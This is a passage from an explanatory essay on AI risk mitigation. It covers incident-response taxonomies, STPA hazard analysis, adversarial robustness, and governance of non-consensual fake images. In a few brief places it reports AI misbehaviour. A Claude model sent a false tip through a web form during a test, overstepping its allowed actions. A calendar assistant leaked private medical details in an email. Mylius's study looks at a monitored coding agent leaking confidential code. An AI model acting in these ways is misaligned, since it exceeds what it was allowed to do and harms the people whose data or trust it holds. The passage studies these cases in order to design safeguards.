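Matching each risk to its own remedy may also be the wrong goal. Bengio and colleagues list their mitigation methods alphabetically and say that each can reduce many types of risk, perhaps including unexpected ones. They recommend layering several imperfect methods. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes instead that deliberate misuse, technical failures and human error need different responses. Both positions are reasonable. The pump limit stops overdoses from several sources, but it does nothing about an attacker who is still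 inside the hospital's network. A useful map would link each measure to several risks and estimate how much it reduces each one.

### What organisations do after an incident

The 13 documents mostly recommend precautions. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) instead studied news reports of what people did after something went wrong. They took 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, the similar AIAAIC collection and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, and used only the first article linked to each entry.

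A language model, GPT-5-mini, listed the actions that each article reported. It found none in 2,803 entries, and a formatting error lost nine more, which left 6,893. The model then drafted categories from the actions, and the researchers compared these by hand with MIT's 23 subgroups. They kept all 23 and added nine. Two of the additions, incident investigation and training or support for people, went into MIT's existing groups. The other seven make up four new groups:

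- **Corrective and restrictive actions:** OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 after an order from the data protection authority.
- **Legal, regulatory and enforcement actions:** the Italian authority's order itself belongs here, as do lawsuits and prosecutions.
- **Financial, economic and market controls:** several technology companies stopped selling facial recognition to the police in 2020.
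- **Avoidance and denial:** a company insists that it obeyed the law and refuses to withdraw its system.

Denial does not reduce any risk, so it is not a mitigation. Popchanovska and colleagues include it because it can delay a real remedy.

GPT-5-mini finally gave each entry up to five labels. The last column of the table leaves out the two subgroups that the researchers added to MIT's own groups:

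| Database | Entries classified | Labels | Share in the nine added subgroups | Share in the four new groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 1,127 | 4,218 | 36.9% | 21% |
| AIAAIC | 1,218 | 4,500 | 37.1% | 25% |
| OECD monitor | 4,548 | 15,276 | 41.9% | 29% |

The difference between the last two columns comes mainly from incident investigation, the most common label in all three databases. MIT's scheme already covered much of this investigation under testing and incident response. The larger change is adding courts, regulators and customers, who can act whether or not the responsible company wants to.

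News coverage probably exaggerates their share. A lawsuit is public and makes a good story, whereas a company may retrain a model without telling anyone. Denial accounts for only about 1% of the labels, but Popchanovska and colleagues think the true figure is higher, because journalists seldom write about a company's silence.

Labels based on a single article can also mix up events. One entry concerns ChatGPT's false statement that a Norwegian man had killed two of his sons. It received a label for restricting a system, but the restriction in the article was Apple's suspension of an unrelated news summary tool. In another entry, the "denial" was an executive telling a protester, "I heard your protest, thank you."

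The labels are fairly consistent. Two people independently labelled 300 entries and reached a kappa of 0.76, and the model's agreement with each of them was higher, at 0.84 and 0.88. But the model and both people worked from the names of the subgroups without their definitions, so their agreement shows that they understood the names in similar ways but doesn't establish that the labels fit the researchers' definitions.

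Responses varied widely in several cases where a language model had made something up. A New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. A Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$812 because its chatbot had misstated the rules for bereavement fares. The technology site CNET corrected more than half of its AI-written stories. These responses seem to have depended less on why the models produced false information than on who relied on it, who lost money and who had authority to act.

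Popchanovska and colleagues warn that a report of a response does not show that anyone carried it out, or that it reduced harm or prevented a repetition. CNET told its staff that it would stop using AI to write articles, but by the following month it was reportedly preparing to start again. The New York fine did not stop lawyers from citing invented cases, since courts in Utah and California later sanctioned others for doing so, but it may have deterred many. To find out, researchers would have to estimate how many lawyers would have cited invented cases without the fine. The team proposes linking responses to later outcomes, such as whether similar incidents recur and how long the harm lasts.

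### From a doctored road sign to a remedy

Gipiškis and colleagues list sources of risk and measures side by side, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative considers a promising way to connect them. Each item has a title and a description but no field that links sources to measures, so readers must infer many of the pairs from the wording and order.

One source in the catalogue is adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model, such as a stop sign with stickers. The catalogue then lists adversarial training, in which developers generate such inputs and train the model to respond to them correctly. This measure fits the source closely, but the entry supports it with only one paper, which the catalogue also cites for the problem, and gives no figure for how many attacks the training stops.

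The next entry is a source of risk that adversarial training itself can create. As training continues, a model's resistance to attacks on unfamiliar data can start to fall, a problem called robust overfitting. Gipiškis and colleagues report that researchers have observed this consistently across various datasets and training methods. The catalogue thus gives stronger evidence for the drawback of adversarial training than for its benefit.

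Then comes a robustness certificate, which the catalogue marks as experimental. This is a proof that small changes to an input will not alter the model's answer. For an image x with a certified radius r, the proof covers every altered image x′ for which

√(Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²) ≤ r

where xᵢ is the brightness of one pixel. Suppose that brightness runs from 0 to 1 and that r is 0.5. A sticker that changes 400 pixels by 0.5 each moves the image a distance of √(400 × 0.25) = 10, far outside the radius. The certificate would be valid and yet offer no guarantee against the sticker. Gipiškis and colleagues add that attackers can use a certificate to aim just outside the protected region.

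The evidence has a similar gap in the case of the hospital's overconfident chatbot. The catalogue lists poor calibration, meaning that a model's confidence does not match how often it is right, and suggests showing users a calibrated confidence figure with each answer. About 90 of every 100 answers marked "90%" should then be correct. The catalogue cites the same single paper for both the risk source and the mitigation. But even a perfectly calibrated figure prevents an overdose only if a tired nurse notices that it is low and checks the dose, and it would take a study of nurses to find out whether this happens.

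The catalogue is more useful as a reminder of what is possible. Gipiškis and colleagues published one relevant measure in 2024, well before Claude sent its false tip through a web form. The measure restricts a model's web access during training so that it can read pages but not, for example, use forms. This would probably have stopped the tip while still letting the model read live websites. Anthropic instead turned off internet access, which prevented both. But the catalogue lists the measure under training, and the tip came from a test, so a company that consulted only the section on evaluations would have missed the measure.

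### What a ranking requires

A list of remedies is also a classification. Readers can find an option in it that nobody had considered, but the list alone isn't enough to choose between options. The choice depends on how much harm each remedy prevents, what it costs, what side effects it has and who can carry it out.

The hospital expected about one harmful overdose a month, or 12 a year. Suppose that a table of approved doses would prevent 80% of them, a pump limit 50%, and a pharmacist who confirms every dose 90%. With invented costs, the comparison might look like this:

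| Measure | Overdoses prevented a year | Cost a year | Cost per overdose prevented | Cost per overdose prevented, with the approved table already in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved table | 9.6 | $40,000 | $4,200 | – |
| Pump limit | 6 | $30,000 | $5,000 | $25,000 |
| Pharmacist | 10.8 | $300,000 | $28,000 | $139,000 |

The pharmacist prevents the most overdoses, but the table costs the least per overdose prevented. Once the table is in use, only 2.4 overdoses a year remain for the other measures to prevent. The last column assumes that the pump and the pharmacist would each catch the same share of these as before. A hospital therefore cannot rank remedies one at a time and buy the top two. It also has to decide whether preventing one more overdose is worth $139,000, which depends on values as well as budgets.

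Neither the MIT database nor the response taxonomy contains figures like these. Saeri and colleagues say theirs does not evaluate effectiveness, cost or how mitigations interact. Some studies measure effects, such as the experiment that gave teams of AI agents a safety lead, and Moonshot's test of Kimi with and without hacking material in its training. Such a comparison requires a way to measure the danger. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) asks whether existing frameworks provide one or "stop at the catalog", and notes that MIT's risk database is not meant to show how to measure any of its risks.

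The safeguards' side effects could change how the hospital ranks them. A pump limit might delay a high dose that a patient needs, and a pharmacist would also catch mistakes unrelated to the chatbot.

The choice also depends on who can act. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* divides responsibility into who can address a risk, who ought to, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. These may be different people. Perhaps only the company that built the chatbot can make it use the approved table, whereas the hospital can set a limit on its own pumps. If the company refuses or takes a year to make the change, the hospital should start with the pumps, even though the table would prevent more overdoses at a lower cost for each.

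## Methods that derive safeguards from an analysis of the system

The hospital compared three measures but had no way of knowing whether they were the right three. Safety engineers have methods for deriving a list of candidate measures from a study of the system itself. One of the most widely used is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of the engineer Nancy Leveson's work on accidents in complex systems. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to carry it out.

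Many older methods identify parts that might fail and what each failure could cause. STPA also covers accidents in which every part does what its designers specified. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to turn off the engines as soon as it landed. Engineers expected the landing sensors to give false signals when the legs unfolded during the descent, but nobody had included this in the software's requirements. The software turned off the engines 40 metres above the ground. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) traces such a crash to the computer's model of the situation, which wrongly represented the lander as already on the ground.

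### From losses to requirements

The hospital would begin by naming the losses it wants to prevent, such as a patient being injured or dying from too much medicine or from getting an urgent medicine too late. The analysts would then draw a boundary around what the hospital can influence: its staff, pumps and procedures, and the way nurses use the chatbot. The model's training is outside the boundary because another company does it.

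They look for hazards inside the boundary. Leveson and Thomas define a hazard as a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst circumstances. The hazards here are that a child is receiving a dose outside the safe range for their weight and kidneys, or is going without medicine they urgently need. A wrong answer from the chatbot is only a possible cause of a hazard. Reversing each hazard gives a first, very general rule, such as "every dose must be within the safe range".

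The second step is a diagram of who directs whom and what information comes back. For the ward, it might contain these links:

| Who directs | Whom or what | Instruction | Information that comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | Nurses and pharmacists | When a dose needs a second check | Incident reports |
| Pharmacist | Nurse | Use this dose, or change it | The child's details, if the nurse asks for a check |
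| Nurse | Pump | Start, change or stop an infusion | The pump's display |

The chatbot gives the nurse information, not orders, but that could change. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) points out that an AI system in effect directs the staff if their employer requires them to follow it.

Drawing the diagram can be enough to reveal a gap. Suppose the laboratory sends new kidney results to the doctors' computer, but nobody passes them on to the nurse who set the pump. The nurse then controls the infusion without the information needed to do so safely.

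In the third step, the analysts take each instruction and ask how it could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas list four ways, which look like this for the nurse's instruction to the pump:

| Problem | On the ward |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives the instruction | The nurse does not start an antibiotic that a very ill child needs |
| Giving it is unsafe | The nurse starts an infusion at a dose too high for the child's kidneys |
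| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The nurse starts the infusion before anyone has checked the dose |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The nurse leaves the infusion running at the old dose after the child's kidneys have got worse |

Each entry has to state the circumstances because starting an infusion is usually the right thing to do. Leveson and Thomas say that the four categories are provably complete. Like the guarantee that Critch and Russell's yes/no questions provide, this one covers only the categories, so an analyst can still overlook a dangerous situation that belongs in one of them.

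In the fourth step, analysts use the handbook's prompts to work backwards from each unsafe instruction to its possible causes. The person or program giving the instruction may have broken down, followed a bad rule or received an unsafe order from someone else. It may also have misunderstood the situation because information was missing, late, wrong or misread. To cover security, the analysts also ask whether an attacker could have interfered. They then consider how a correct instruction could be carried out wrongly, for example if the pump delivers the medicine faster than its display shows.

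These prompts lead to all five candidate sources of the excessive dose. Four of them could mislead the nurse, and the fifth, the missing check at night, lets the mistake go uncaught.

The infusion can last too long even when everyone follows the rules and all the equipment works. On Monday the chatbot gives a correct dose. On Tuesday the child's kidneys get worse and the result goes to the doctors' computer, but the nurse has no reason to ask the chatbot again. The antibiotic may never start because the nurse is waiting for the only pharmacist on duty, who has a queue of other doses to check.

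The analysts can now write requirements against these causes:

1. The pump must not exceed the approved limit for the child's weight and latest kidney test unless a pharmacist or doctor has confirmed the dose.
2. When a new test shows that a child's kidneys have got worse, the nurse in charge of the infusion must receive an alert, and a pharmacist or doctor must review the dose within 30 minutes.
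3. A check must not delay an urgent first dose by more than 15 minutes. If no pharmacist has answered by then, the doctor on call must decide.

STPA shows that the second and third requirements need time limits, but the length of each limit has to come from medical knowledge. In Leveson and Thomas's example of an aircraft's automatic brakes, one requirement is that braking must begin within "TBD [to be determined] seconds" of touchdown.

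### The requirements that a source label would miss

If investigators had labelled the original overdose "flawed data", they would probably have thought of better data or an approved table. The label "no second check at night" leads fairly directly to the first requirement. The other two requirements are harder to derive from any label.

The second requirement guards against an overdose in which the data, the chatbot's answer and the nurse's typing were all correct, so there is no faulty source. Under the MIT scheme, a coder might label this case human, unintentional and post-deployment, the same label as for the nurse who typed pounds instead of kilograms. The third requirement guards against a delay that the first requirement could cause. A source classification sorts dangers that somebody has already described, and nobody would have described this delay before proposing the check.

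An experienced pharmacist might have thought of both requirements without any formal method. Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. But they are the method's leading advocates, and they refer readers to workshop presentations for details of the comparisons.

### STPA applied to AI systems

Rismani and colleagues tried STPA on three AI systems, including one that a Dutch hospital was developing to warn of sepsis in premature babies. An audit of the model alone might find its accuracy acceptable, but a doctor could still make the wrong diagnosis by trusting a false alarm too much or misunderstanding a correct one. An analyst can trace such a case back through the diagram to tell whether the weakness lies in the data, the model, the way doctors use it or a combination of these. The team's guideline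 stops before the step of writing requirements, so the study supports STPA more as a way to find causes than as a way to choose safeguards.

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, considered an AI company that lets an agent work on confidential code while people and other programs monitor it. An earlier paper had sketched an argument that this arrangement could be safe. Using STPA, Mylius found further causes of a leak, some of them in the company rather than its software. For example, the staff responsible for shutting down the agent might detect a leak but delay because managers wanted an urgent project finished and the security staff lacked the authority to overrule them. An obvious requirement would be to let the security staff stop the agent without the managers' consent, but someone who knew only that the source was "AI, intentional" would have little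 reason to think of it.

Mylius demonstrated STPA on a small scale, following one of 18 hazards and tracing the causes of four unsafe instructions in a scenario from a paper, not at a real company. The earlier sketch was not meant to be complete, so finding gaps in it does not show that STPA is better than another careful method. Mylius does not claim that it is, and recommends a trial on a real system with information from its developers.

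*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) goes from analysing the system to deriving safeguards. Its example is an AI assistant that can list calendar events, change them and send emails. A user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The assistant moves the meeting and reveals the reason in its email to the user's colleagues. No attacker is involved, and all three tools work as intended.

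The team listed the people affected and what they value, identified the losses to prevent from those values, and derived two requirements. Emails about an event must leave out private information unless the user allows it, and the assistant must promptly tell everyone attending when an event changes. The requirements are in tension because an assistant could meet the first by sending no emails, but it would then violate the second.

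Doshi and colleagues then rewrote both as rules precise enough for a separate program to enforce. One rule blocks any email that would send private details to a person who should not have them. The other requires an email to every attendee after each change. The team used software to search every sequence of steps, up to a fixed length, in a mathematical model of the assistant. The software quickly found leaks without the rules and found none with them. This result depends on the appointment having been correctly marked as private, and the team had not yet built the program to enforce the rules on a real assistant.

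### Safer parts and safer systems

*A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, applies similar reasoning to public policy. It mainly argues that harms come from the way people, organisations and technology interact. Even if each company reduces the hazards in its own part of a system, the total harm may not fall.

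The hospital's figures show how this could happen. Suppose the developer halves the rate of serious errors on the 1,000 monthly questions, from one answer in 200 to one in 400. The nurses come to trust the chatbot and check it less, so that they and the alarms catch only three errors in five instead of four:

before: 1,000 × 1/200 × 1/5 = 1 overdose a month

after: 1,000 × 1/400 × 2/5 = 1 overdose a month

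In this example, the chatbot is twice as reliable, but the children are no safer because its answers are checked less. The numbers are invented, and the hospital would have been better off if checking had dropped by less. To know which will happen, the developer would have to study the ward as well as the model. A mistake can also get through when every step works as intended. Popchanovska and colleagues describe how a plausible but wrong answer from an AI system can pass through review, publication and a final decision in this way.

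The essay's example from outside AI is Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people in 2005. People saw the broken levee as the hazard, so the response concentrated on a $14.5 billion flood control system. Weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths. This does not show that the money was badly spent, since fewer people need rescuing if the water stays out.

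The essay's main case is sexual images of real people that others make or share without their consent. AI has made convincing fakes easy to produce. Companies and lawmakers in the United States have acted, or promised to act, at many points:

| Point of intervention | Action |
|---|---|
| Training data | AI companies promised to keep such images out of their datasets, and to remove nude images from the training data of some models |
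| Model | Developers promised to test repeatedly whether their models produce these images |
| Sharing of software | GitHub, a site where programmers share code, promised to ban tools meant for making them |
| Payment | Payment companies promised to help detect and limit payments to businesses that produce or publish them |
| Search | Microsoft promised a trial of removing copies of reported images from its search results |
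| Publication | A 2022 law lets victims sue people who disclose their intimate images, and a 2025 law covers fakes and requires platforms to remove images that victims report |

The MIT scheme classifies making a fake image of a colleague as "human, intentional, post-deployment." A map of how people make, find and sell such images includes everyone whose services the business depends on, so it suggests talking to payment companies, which the label does not.

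The essay also considers who is best placed to do each job. A company that assembles a dataset can clean it once for every model that developers later train on it. But it may know little about abuse, so it needs help from non-profit services such as StopNCII and Take It Down, which work with victims and keep databases for recognising reported images. No detector can catch every fake, and the essay argues that victims should ultimately set the standard for removal.

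These measures are still mostly promises and legal duties, and the essay gives no figures on whether the abuse has declined. It also cites contrary evidence from AISI that changes to training data alone may be highly effective against certain harms from open-weight models. A safeguard in one place can work well if every route to the harm passes through that place. All the hospital's infusions go through a pump, so a pump limit helps against dangers from many sources. Sexual images can come from many models or from an ordinary camera, so a safeguard in one model leaves most routes open.

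The essay recommends that policymakers start by mapping the technical and organisational parts involved in a particular harm. It also recommends that organisations using AI assess their own specific uses instead of every possible risk, and that both developers and users bring in outside experts. Some safety frameworks instead start with a model's dangerous capabilities and work forward to the harm that might follow. But working backwards from a harm requires somebody to think of the harm first. A new capability may be the earliest sign of a danger that has not yet harmed anyone, so there is good reason to use both approaches.

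### Costs and blind spots

A detailed study of one system takes time. In the case studies by Rismani and colleagues, the lead researcher met two specialists every month for eight months to understand an automatic insulin system, and held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people to understand image generators. Mylius cites a quicker example from Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in the company's services. Had Google known of these defects earlier, it could probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The effort seems worthwhile, although Thomas, the handbook's co-author, also co-wrote the report on the trial.

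The quality of the result depends on the analysts. The search for unsafe instructions relies heavily on their expertise, according to *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023). Beginners can also get stuck when they trace causes. Thomas (2025) offers a more formal procedure in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* to guide them and reveal gaps.

AI may do some of the analysis. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that language models were effective at going through the checklist of unsafe instructions. Such tools also create hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to AI tools that perform safety analyses and found hazards such as a tool emailing its report while errors remain unresolved.

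STPA does not estimate likelihoods. Leveson and Thomas call it a worst-case method, and they argue that software and people do not fail at random in the way failure-rate calculations assume. Mylius adds that data on the most serious AI risks are scarce, so expert judgement may be the best available guide. Both points are fair, but if the hospital can afford only one of the last two requirements, it still needs to know how often children's kidneys get worse during an infusion and how often a check delays an urgent dose. The hospital can use STPA to identify which losses each requirement would prevent, and can rank those losses by severity, but it has to get the frequencies from its own records.

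The method is also harder to apply to general-purpose models. Doshi and colleagues chose a calendar assistant because precise requirements are hard to write for an agent that might do almost anything. A company can analyse how its model is used on a hospital ward, but it cannot draw a separate diagram for every customer. The method therefore suits the hospital better than the developer of a model with a billion users.

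The analysts may also leave something out of the diagram. Rismani and colleagues note that the analysts' choices and values affect the result, and recommend that several people with different backgrounds do the analysis and compare their lists. They also warn that an update to a model can outpace the safeguards around it. The hospital's analysts put the company that trains the chatbot outside their boundary, and none of their three requirements concerns updates.

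Rismani and colleagues suggest using existing taxonomies of harm when listing the losses, and a source classification could similarly help in listing the causes. If the hospital's analysts went through the MIT scheme's answers one by one, "intentional" would lead them to look for attackers, a step that is optional in STPA, and "pre-deployment" would lead them to the company outside their boundary. They might then add a fourth requirement, that the company tell the pharmacy about any change to the dosing table before nurses start to use it.
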